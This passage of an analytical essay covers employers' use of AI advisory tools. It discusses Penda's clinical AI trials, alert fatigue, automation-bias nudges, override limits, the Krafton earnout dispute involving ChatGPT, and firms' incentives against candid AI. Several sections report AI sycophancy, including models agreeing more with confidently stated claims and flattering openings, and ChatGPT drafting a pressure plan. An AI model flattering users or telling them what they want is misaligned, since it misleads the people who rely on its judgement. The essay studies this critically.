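Korom and colleagues credit the coaching with much of the improvement. It probably helped, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the tool as a whole reduced errors. The coaching came soon after the speed repairs, and no group had the repairs without the coaching. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the improvement between the two periods falls just short of statistical significance for treatment and further short for diagnosis. An employer that wants to know how much coaching helps could coach a random half of its staff first.

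The rankings also failed with some clinicians. Among those who left the most visits in red, the rate began to rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged. Telling someone they are in the bottom tenth may encourage them to improve, or it may convince them that the ranking doesn't matter.

The median visit also took longer with the AI, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the AI averted one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, so averting each one took roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time, and the AI prevented other kinds of error in that time too. That looks worthwhile for the employer, but it may look worse to a clinician with a full waiting room and no extra time in the shift.

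OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The physicians were not told which visits involved the AI, which protects against some bias. But they saw only the written record, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better. Patients' own reports did not clearly differ between the groups. A week later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

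Heeding an alert might even displease patients. In a later analysis, 7.9% of patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be happier when they get one.

### A trial without added incentives

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a more independent study. The trial randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The trial added no incentives or enforcement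 to make clinicians use the AI's advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

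The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, perhaps because the groups worked in different places. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't solve the problem that failures were rare. The researchers had planned a trial big enough to detect a 50% drop in the failure rate. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

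The written records did improve. Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and visits with the AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and running the AI cost four cents per patient. If the better plans helped patients, the effect was too small for this trial to detect.

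The two studies measured different outcomes, and both found better records, so they don't show that coaching reduces errors and that the tool fails without it. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same chain, so some of its clinicians had probably already been coached, including some who now worked without the AI. If they kept their improved habits, the difference between the groups would shrink.

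### A thousand red alerts

The most useful part of the trial for an employer is the expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The trial also breaks down their responses by whether the alert was good or bad.

| Panel's rating of the alert | Number | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
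|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the alert was justified, and concluded that 71.6% were not. Only 214 of these 716 unjustified decisions were refusals. In 487 the clinician followed part of the advice, and in 15 all of it. A decision could be unjustified after following part of the advice if, for example, the clinician ordered the recommended test but kept an unnecessary antibiotic.

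The panel seems to have applied a strict standard and accepted little besides full compliance with good alerts. It judged 180 decisions to follow an alert in full to be justified, which is the same as the number of good alerts that clinicians followed in full. The panel may also have missed reasons that clinicians never wrote down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

Clinicians could partly tell good alerts from bad ones. They refused unsafe alerts almost twice as often as good ones, but they fully followed about a fifth of each. Clinicians had been similarly compliant with the earlier, push-button version. In Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, the AI made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 visits, and clinicians adopted 67 of them at least in part. Follow-up found that no patients were harmed as a result.

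Penda's figures favour pushing clinicians to defer more to the AI. If they had acted on every red alert in the sample, they would have followed another 206 safe and appropriate alerts and another 17 unsafe ones. That is about 12 good alerts for each unsafe one, so full obedience would do more good than harm unless an unsafe alert did 12 times as much harm as a good one prevented. Not all of the good alerts were necessarily important, though. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinician who credits the AI with prompting her to find an infant's heart defect, told NPR that its recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. If only half of the good alerts matter, the ratio is still about six to one.

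### Fewer objections

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts when there are too many of them or when too few are worth reading. Penda ran into it repeatedly. In testing, the AI raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but the clinics could not manage the much longer histories needed to address them all, so Penda relaxed the standard. Because of a bug, acknowledging an alert also triggered another check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which could produce a string of irrelevant pop-ups. Even after Penda fixed these problems, some clinicians complained about too many prompts and advice that kept changing.

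The obvious remedy is for the AI to object less often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people recruited online, who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's response and could then switch. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group always got advice, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI recommended whichever of two equally good options the participant hadn't chosen. The study therefore compares silence with objections that were often not worth making.

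On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly took this advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, and 38.2% of the time if it had always spoken. Everyone else took it less often if the AI had sometimes stayed silent (68.1%) than if it had always spoken (73.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. Participants' responses to the AI's silences varied with how skilled they thought they were, but not detectably with their actual accuracy.

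Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the benefit to people spending less effort weighing up advice. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort with the quieter AI, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. The advice in the study was also always sound and nobody's career was at stake, so employers should test whether doctors or lawyers respond in the same way.

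An employer that suppresses an AI's weak objections misses the errors they would have caught. In the invented firm from earlier sections, the AI could raise all 125 of its objections, of which 80 are correct, or only its surest 60, of which 50 are correct. Suppose professionals heed correct objections at the same rates as the self-rated experts accepted advice and, for now, that they never give in to a mistaken one.

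| | All 125 objections | Surest 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections heeded | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Errors averted | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| Errors created if they heed mistaken objections half as often | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Net errors averted in that case | 22.0 | 24.0 |

So less fatigue alone does not justify the quieter tool, because the firm loses more correct objections than it regains through closer attention. The quieter tool is better only once the firm also counts the mistaken objections its staff would have obeyed. A firm with inexperienced staff might lose on both counts, since they may depend on steady guidance and accept less of it when it becomes irregular.

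Staff can also mistake silence for approval. Penda added its green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but physicians still found treatment errors in about a third of visits where the AI's last response on treatment was green. An AI should therefore send one signal when it has checked a decision and found no problem, and a different one when it can't tell whether there is a problem.

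When the AI raises no objection, an employer also needs to know whether its evidence is weak or it is silent because the user dislikes objections. The user can't tell, since they see no objection in either case. A feature like Penda's shadow mode could record the objections that the AI withheld, so that the employer could check whether they were weak or unwelcome.

### Warning people about the AI's mistakes

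Penda's coaching was meant to stop clinicians from dismissing good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a measure meant to stop them from accepting bad advice. In the study, 72 physicians trained in AI received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, as in the earlier planted-error trial with 44 physicians.

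Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. They saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy score and a traffic light based on the average rating of three other AI models. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

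This looks inexpensive for a hospital, since three more models can check every answer without taking a doctor's time. It is less clear what doctors think of it, because Qazi and colleagues report scores but not satisfaction. A warning light on the AI's advice should at least bother doctors less than one on their own decisions, since the mistake isn't theirs. But it gives busy doctors one more signal to read, and it would add to their fatigue if it often turned red without good reason.

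The larger risk is that the traffic light turns green on wrong advice. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Real errors may be different, because models that learned from similar material can have the same gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI's advice is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the light wrongly turns red on nine of the 90 sound ones. If the other models catch eight of the errors, two of the 83 green lights (2.4%) are wrong. If they catch only four, six of the 87 green lights (6.9%) are wrong. A doctor who has learned to trust green would check the advice less carefully when all four models are mistaken.

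The result also doesn't show which part of the nudge worked, or how much of the gain came from rejecting bad recommendations rather than accepting good ones. In a hospital where fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong, the warnings would have fewer errors to prevent.

### Making people think first

An employer can also make the AI's advice harder to accept without thought. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they clicked for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown the AI's suggestion and an explanation from the start. But they gave their worst ratings to the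 designs that reduced this most.

A professional choosing her own tool might well reject the version that makes her wait, but an employer can require it. However, an employer that used a satisfaction survey to decide whether to renew would probably drop the most effective design.

The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may help least with staff who rarely check. People who answer first tend to discount good advice, so requiring staff to answer first could make things worse at a firm where they already ignore correct objections. Penda's red pop-up is a milder version because clinicians have to stop and read it but don't have to defend anything.

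### Restricting overrides

An employer can also limit its staff's freedom to overrule the software. The best evidence on whether that would help comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

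After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly been using good information that the test lacked, such as an impression from the interview, the workers they chose should have stayed longer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

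Companies could therefore gain by restricting overrides. Managers would presumably resent losing control over whom they work with, and some would have reason to, since a result about averages doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A complete ban would also leave nobody able to catch the test's faults. A firm could limit overrides instead, which would let managers keep using them where they felt surest.

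The hiring study's researchers could also judge overrides by their results, because a company learns within months whether a new worker has stayed. At Penda, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so the trial's researchers had to rely on a panel's opinion of whether each decision was justified. Law firms and banks often learn the outcome much later, so they should be slower to take decisions away from their staff.

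### Rewarding good judgement instead of obedience

Visibly deferring to an AI could hurt a professional's reputation in the earlier example, but Penda ranked clinicians by their "left in red" rates, so deferring improved their standing. An employer can easily take this too far. The table uses the same professional as before, who lost $200 in reputation by deferring and had a 1% chance of being blamed for a mistaken override, and changes only how deferring affects her reputation.

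| Effect of deferring on her reputation | How sure she must be that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| Loses $200 | 64% |
| No effect | 45% |
| Gains $200 | 27% |

Without the embarrassment, she comes close to following whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If the employer replaces the embarrassment with an equal reward, she follows advice she thinks is probably wrong. A mandatory pop-up that also records that she saw the warning pushes her further in that direction, because she would be blamed more for overriding it.

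The "left in red" rate has a second weakness: the AI decides whether the clinician has fixed the problem. A clinician can turn a red light green by changing the treatment, but may also be able to do it by adding a sentence to the notes. Conversely, one clinician complained that the AI kept marking injections red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who was right to refuse to change the treatment would therefore rank below one who gave in.

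Penda's rate still helped managers find problems, including slow software and late note-taking as well as clinicians who ignored good advice. To rank or reward people, an employer would do better to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of alerts and give equal credit for following a good one and rejecting a bad one. The panel in the *Nature Medicine* trial did something close to this, although an employer might reasonably give partial credit for following the important half of an alert. Reviewers cost more than an automatic count, but a chain with over a thousand visits a day would need to review only a small fraction of them.

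## Where the firm wants agreement and the individual wants candour

Penda's managers wanted the AI's objections to change what clinicians did, but not every employer would want that. Leaders can like agreement as much as their staff do, and some firms profit from mistakes that harm their clients. Some professionals, meanwhile, seek out criticism even when nobody requires them to.

### The chief executive who asked a chatbot

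In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. Krafton paid $500 million and promised an *earnout*, a further payment of up to $250 million depending on the studio's revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, including the timing of releases, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for serious misconduct. The dispute that followed went to trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and the judge's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), quotes many of Krafton's internal messages.

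In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an earnout of about $192 million, though Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, the chief executive, had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He wrote that it wasn't about the money and that "it just feels awful to be taken advantage of". He also told one of the founders that he would have to answer for the fall in the studio's book value. Krafton needed to know whether it could lawfully avoid the payment, but Kim also had his own reputation to protect.

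By the end of May, Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department, and he soon began to consider dismissing the three men. Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told him that the game was not in bad shape, which could matter in a lawsuit. On 2 June she warned that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed them for cause, and that it would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract and asked her to contact the legal department.

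Kim heard much the same objection from a colleague and from ChatGPT, and acted on neither. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the talks failed. Its plan included telling fans that Krafton was protecting the game's quality, locking down the studio's publishing rights on the online store Steam, preparing legal memos and seeking outside advice. Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month.

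On 1 July, after talks had stalled, Krafton dismissed all three, saying they intended to release the game too early. In court it gave different reasons. In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Will ruled that those reasons were pretexts and that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing the three and taking control of the studio. She reinstated Gill, told Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, which was 258 days according to Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026).

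She left damages for later, but the two sides had settled by 1 July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff. Gill, who resigned as part of the settlement, said staff would receive significantly more than under the original terms (PC Gamer, *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*).

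### How much the chatbot caused

Fortune (2026) reported that Kim "didn't call his lawyers" and opened ChatGPT instead. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, his lawyers told him no and the chatbot told him yes. The court's opinion doesn't support either version. The legal department was involved before and after Kim consulted ChatGPT, the warning the judge quotes came from Park, and the chatbot's first recorded answer was discouraging.

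| Step | Origin, according to the court's opinion |
|---|---|
| Wanting to avoid the earnout | Kim, before he consulted ChatGPT |
| Considering dismissals | Kim, before he consulted ChatGPT |
| Setting up the task force | ChatGPT's suggestion |
| Message to fans, Steam lockout, legal preparations | ChatGPT's plan |
| Dismissing the three men | Not in the part of the plan that the opinion quotes; Krafton's head of strategy proposed a takeover on 27 June |

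ChatGPT therefore supplied methods for something Kim already wanted to do. One of them, the Steam lockout, helped Krafton take the control that the judge later ordered it to give back. But she based her ruling on the contract and Krafton's changing excuses, and it would have been the same if a consultant had written the plan. Krafton's strategy chief and legal department might also have come up with similar tactics.

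It isn't clear that ChatGPT was sycophantic. An AI can say that an earnout is hard to cancel, and then explain how to pressure the people owed it, without changing its view of the contract. Kim wrote to Park that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult, which may mean that its earlier answers were more encouraging. Nobody can check, because Kim deleted the chat. A candid AI would at least have pointed out, while drafting the plan, that locking the studio out of Steam conflicted with the studio's right to decide when to launch. We can't tell from the opinion whether ChatGPT did.

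### Executives as users

Kim's position is common if TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* is right that senior leaders hear little disagreement. Employees hold back their concerns and advisers work out which answer the leader prefers, so an AI assistant appeals to leaders as a private place to test ideas. This is an analyst's argument rather than a finding. The article cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions, but that figure doesn't show what kind of answer they want.

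How executives phrase their requests may matter more than their rank. TechTarget describes a study by the AI Security Institute in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, but 24 percentage points more when they stated the same idea as a claim. The gap widened as users sounded more certain. A chief executive who types "explain why divestment is correct" may therefore get a more sycophantic answer than one who asks whether it is correct.

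*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users' forecasts became less accurate, and the other group's became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

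The finding about accuracy is weaker than it sounds because, unlike the difference in optimism, it depends on what one share price did. Anyone who revised downwards would look wise if Nvidia's price ended up below most of the first forecasts, but the same revisions might have favoured the ChatGPT group if the price had soared.

The experiment also didn't test for sycophancy. A sycophantic AI would have given optimists higher figures than pessimists, whereas an AI that extrapolated Nvidia's past rise, one of the researchers' possible explanations, would have raised both groups' estimates. The experiment does suggest that executives who replace a discussion with a chatbot can lose a useful source of caution. TechTarget recommends appointing a named person to challenge the leader's premise, with enough status to disagree without being penalised. Park disagreed in writing and Kim continued anyway,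 so status may not be enough unless the challenger can also delay the decision.

### Firms that profit from mistakes

The earnout also gave Krafton a reason to dislike good news about the game. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every extra dollar, up to the $250 million limit. Even if each extra dollar had been pure profit, Krafton would have lost $2.12 on it. Only about $61.5 million of extra revenue would have triggered the projected payment of $192 million. An expert witness testified that Krafton therefore had an incentive to delay launches, and that the sellers' main protection was their control over the studio.

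Krafton would not have welcomed an AI that correctly told its managers the game was ready. Some of its own employees were inconveniently candid. Krafton's creative director thought the early version should come out that year, as the studio wanted. Another employee told a colleague that people seemed to be inventing excuses not to pay.

A more ordinary arrangement can have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank advises a client on buying a competitor and earns $5 million only if the deal closes. The bank's analyst has overvalued the competitor, and the client will lose $40 million if it buys. If nobody at the bank knew about the error, the bank will eventually bear 5% of that loss in settlements and lost business. If a stored objection shows that the bank ignored a warning, it will bear 15%.

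| | Bank's result | Client's loss before compensation |
|---|---|---|
| No objection, deal closes | +$3 million | $40 million |
| AI objects, deal closes anyway | −$1 million | $40 million |
| AI objects, bank stops the deal | $0 | None |

The AI's objection saves the client $40 million, but the bank does best if it never hears the objection. Once it has, its best choice is to stop the deal and give up a $3 million gain. A bank with many deals like this one would not buy a candid tool and might even pay to avoid one.

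In general, the bank wants to know about an error only if the share of the client's loss that it would bear without a warning is greater than

fee / client's loss = 5 / 40 = 12.5%.

If just 64% of the AI's objections were correct, as in the example at the start, and the bank stopped every deal the AI objected to, that share would have to be about 20%, because the bank would also lose fees on sound deals.

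Either of two changes would make the bank want the objection. The client could pay the $5 million whether or not the deal closes, so the bank would keep the full fee if it stopped a bad deal and only $3 million if it let the deal through. Alternatively, since punishing only firms that ignore warnings gives them a reason to avoid warnings, courts could treat a bank that failed to check as harshly as one that ignored a warning. With a 15% share in both cases, the bank would lose $1 million by staying ignorant.

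The Krafton figures come from a real contract, but the bank example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public evidence of a bank or law firm turning down a candid AI for this reason. Many firms also depend on repeat clients, which would increase the bank's share of the loss. Still, the example reverses the usual assumption about who wants candour. An analyst who gets none of the fee, but whose name is on the valuation, might want an objection that her bank would rather not hear. She might even use an unapproved tool to get it.

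### Professionals who ask for criticism

A solo practitioner usually bears far more of the loss from her errors than the break-even share in the earlier example. No colleague sees her being corrected, so an objection takes her time but does little harm to her standing. If no partner reads her drafts, an AI may be the only critic of her work before the opposing lawyer.

A solo practitioner has difficulty finding out which tools are candid. Suppose testing one on closed cases takes 20 hours, at $250 an hour. A firm with 500 lawyers would pay $10 per lawyer for the test, while she would pay $5,000. The lawyers with the most to gain from candour may therefore be the least able to check for it, unless a bar association or similar body publishes test results. This too is an argument from incentives, since the studies of user preferences did not look at solo practitioners separately.

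Junior lawyers at large firms have partners to correct them, but may prefer to hear about their mistakes from AI first. In *The feedback paradox* (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026), Zeynep Ersin, chief innovation officer of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, writes that asking AI to critique a draft quickly became one of the most common uses she saw among the firm's lawyers. They asked about the strength, tone and clarity of an argument, feedback that many of them might hesitate to request from a supervisor.

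Ersin's explanation is that an AI's criticism comes without a relationship to manage. She cites a meta-analysis in which feedback made people perform worse about a third of the time, particularly when it turned their attention from the work to themselves. She also cites personality profiles in which lawyers tend to score low on resilience to criticism. But her claim about what lawyers do with AI is based on her own observations as an executive at the firm, not on a survey or count. The firm also has an interest in showing that its approach to AI works.

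Better data exist on the general point about privacy. The freelancers in Almog's experiment accepted a more accurate AI's answers more often when the person evaluating them couldn't see them do it. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots supply. Neither study involved lawyers, though, and asking for a critique is easier than receiving an objection, because a lawyer chooses when to ask and probably does so when she already has doubts. Penda's clinicians, similarly, pressed the AI button mainly for puzzling cases.

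Jordan Furlong, who writes about the legal profession, worries about the opposite tendency. In *Another Brilliant Idea! the Hidden Dangers of Sycophantic AI*, a 2025 column in Slaw, he points out that many lawyers hardly ever hear praise at work. He argues that an AI's compliments will therefore affect them more strongly, and that for many associates the AI will be their biggest fan at the firm. His evidence is his own experience with ChatGPT, which began by praising his "very disciplined and wise instinct" when he asked it to attack one of his ideas.

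Most of Furlong's examples are flattering openings, which can still be followed by useful criticism. He worries that praise makes people less sceptical of their own ideas before they reach the criticism. That is plausible, but he offers no data on whether associates who get more praise from an AI correct fewer mistakes.

Ersin and Furlong could both be right about the same associate. She may ask an AI for criticism because nobody will see it, and enjoy its praise because she gets so little elsewhere. Her firm needs to know whether she prefers criticism or praise when the criticism would be of her main argument rather than her third paragraph. It could find out by randomly giving associates a blunt or a flattering version of the same tool, then comparing how often they fix serious flaws and which version they ask to keep.

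### When buyer and user want the same thing

Making professionals share the losses from their errors works only if someone discovers an error while the professional still has something to lose. If an analyst would bear 10% of a loss, but there is only a 50% chance that someone traces it to her in time, her expected share is 5%.

Private correction lowers the cost of each objection. If half of the $200 cost in the opening example is lost standing, correcting professionals in private lowers the break-even share from 6.25% to about 3.1%. The table shows whether a professional with a 10% share would want the candid tool.

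| Chance that someone traces the error in time | Effective share | Colleagues see the correction | Correction is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 5% | No | Yes |
| 20% | 2% | No | No |

Privacy can make up for a short delay in feedback but not a long one. Candid AI is therefore more promising for work such as checking citations, where a lawyer can confirm within minutes that a court has overruled a case, than for valuations or corporate strategy. Park and ChatGPT raised their objections with Kim in private, but the ruling that proved them right came nine months later, and it was Krafton that owed the money.

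Professionals who get fast feedback also learn which objections deserve attention, and they can judge a tool by the errors it caught instead of by how pleasant it was.

Privacy spares Ersin's lawyers the embarrassment of needing the AI's criticism, but it also lets them escape blame for ignoring it, because no one else knows. An employer could keep the criticism private and still hold professionals responsible by reviewing a random sample of their finished work. But it should not promise complete secrecy, because executives' conversations with AI may not be legally privileged and may become evidence, as Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns in its discussion of the Krafton case.

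None of this helps if the firm itself gains from the mistake. If the analyst's bonus comes out of the bank's $5 million fee, both she and the bank want a tool that doesn't point the mistake out. The client is then the customer for candour, and it can require its advisers to use a candid AI or pay them the same fee whether or not the deal closes.
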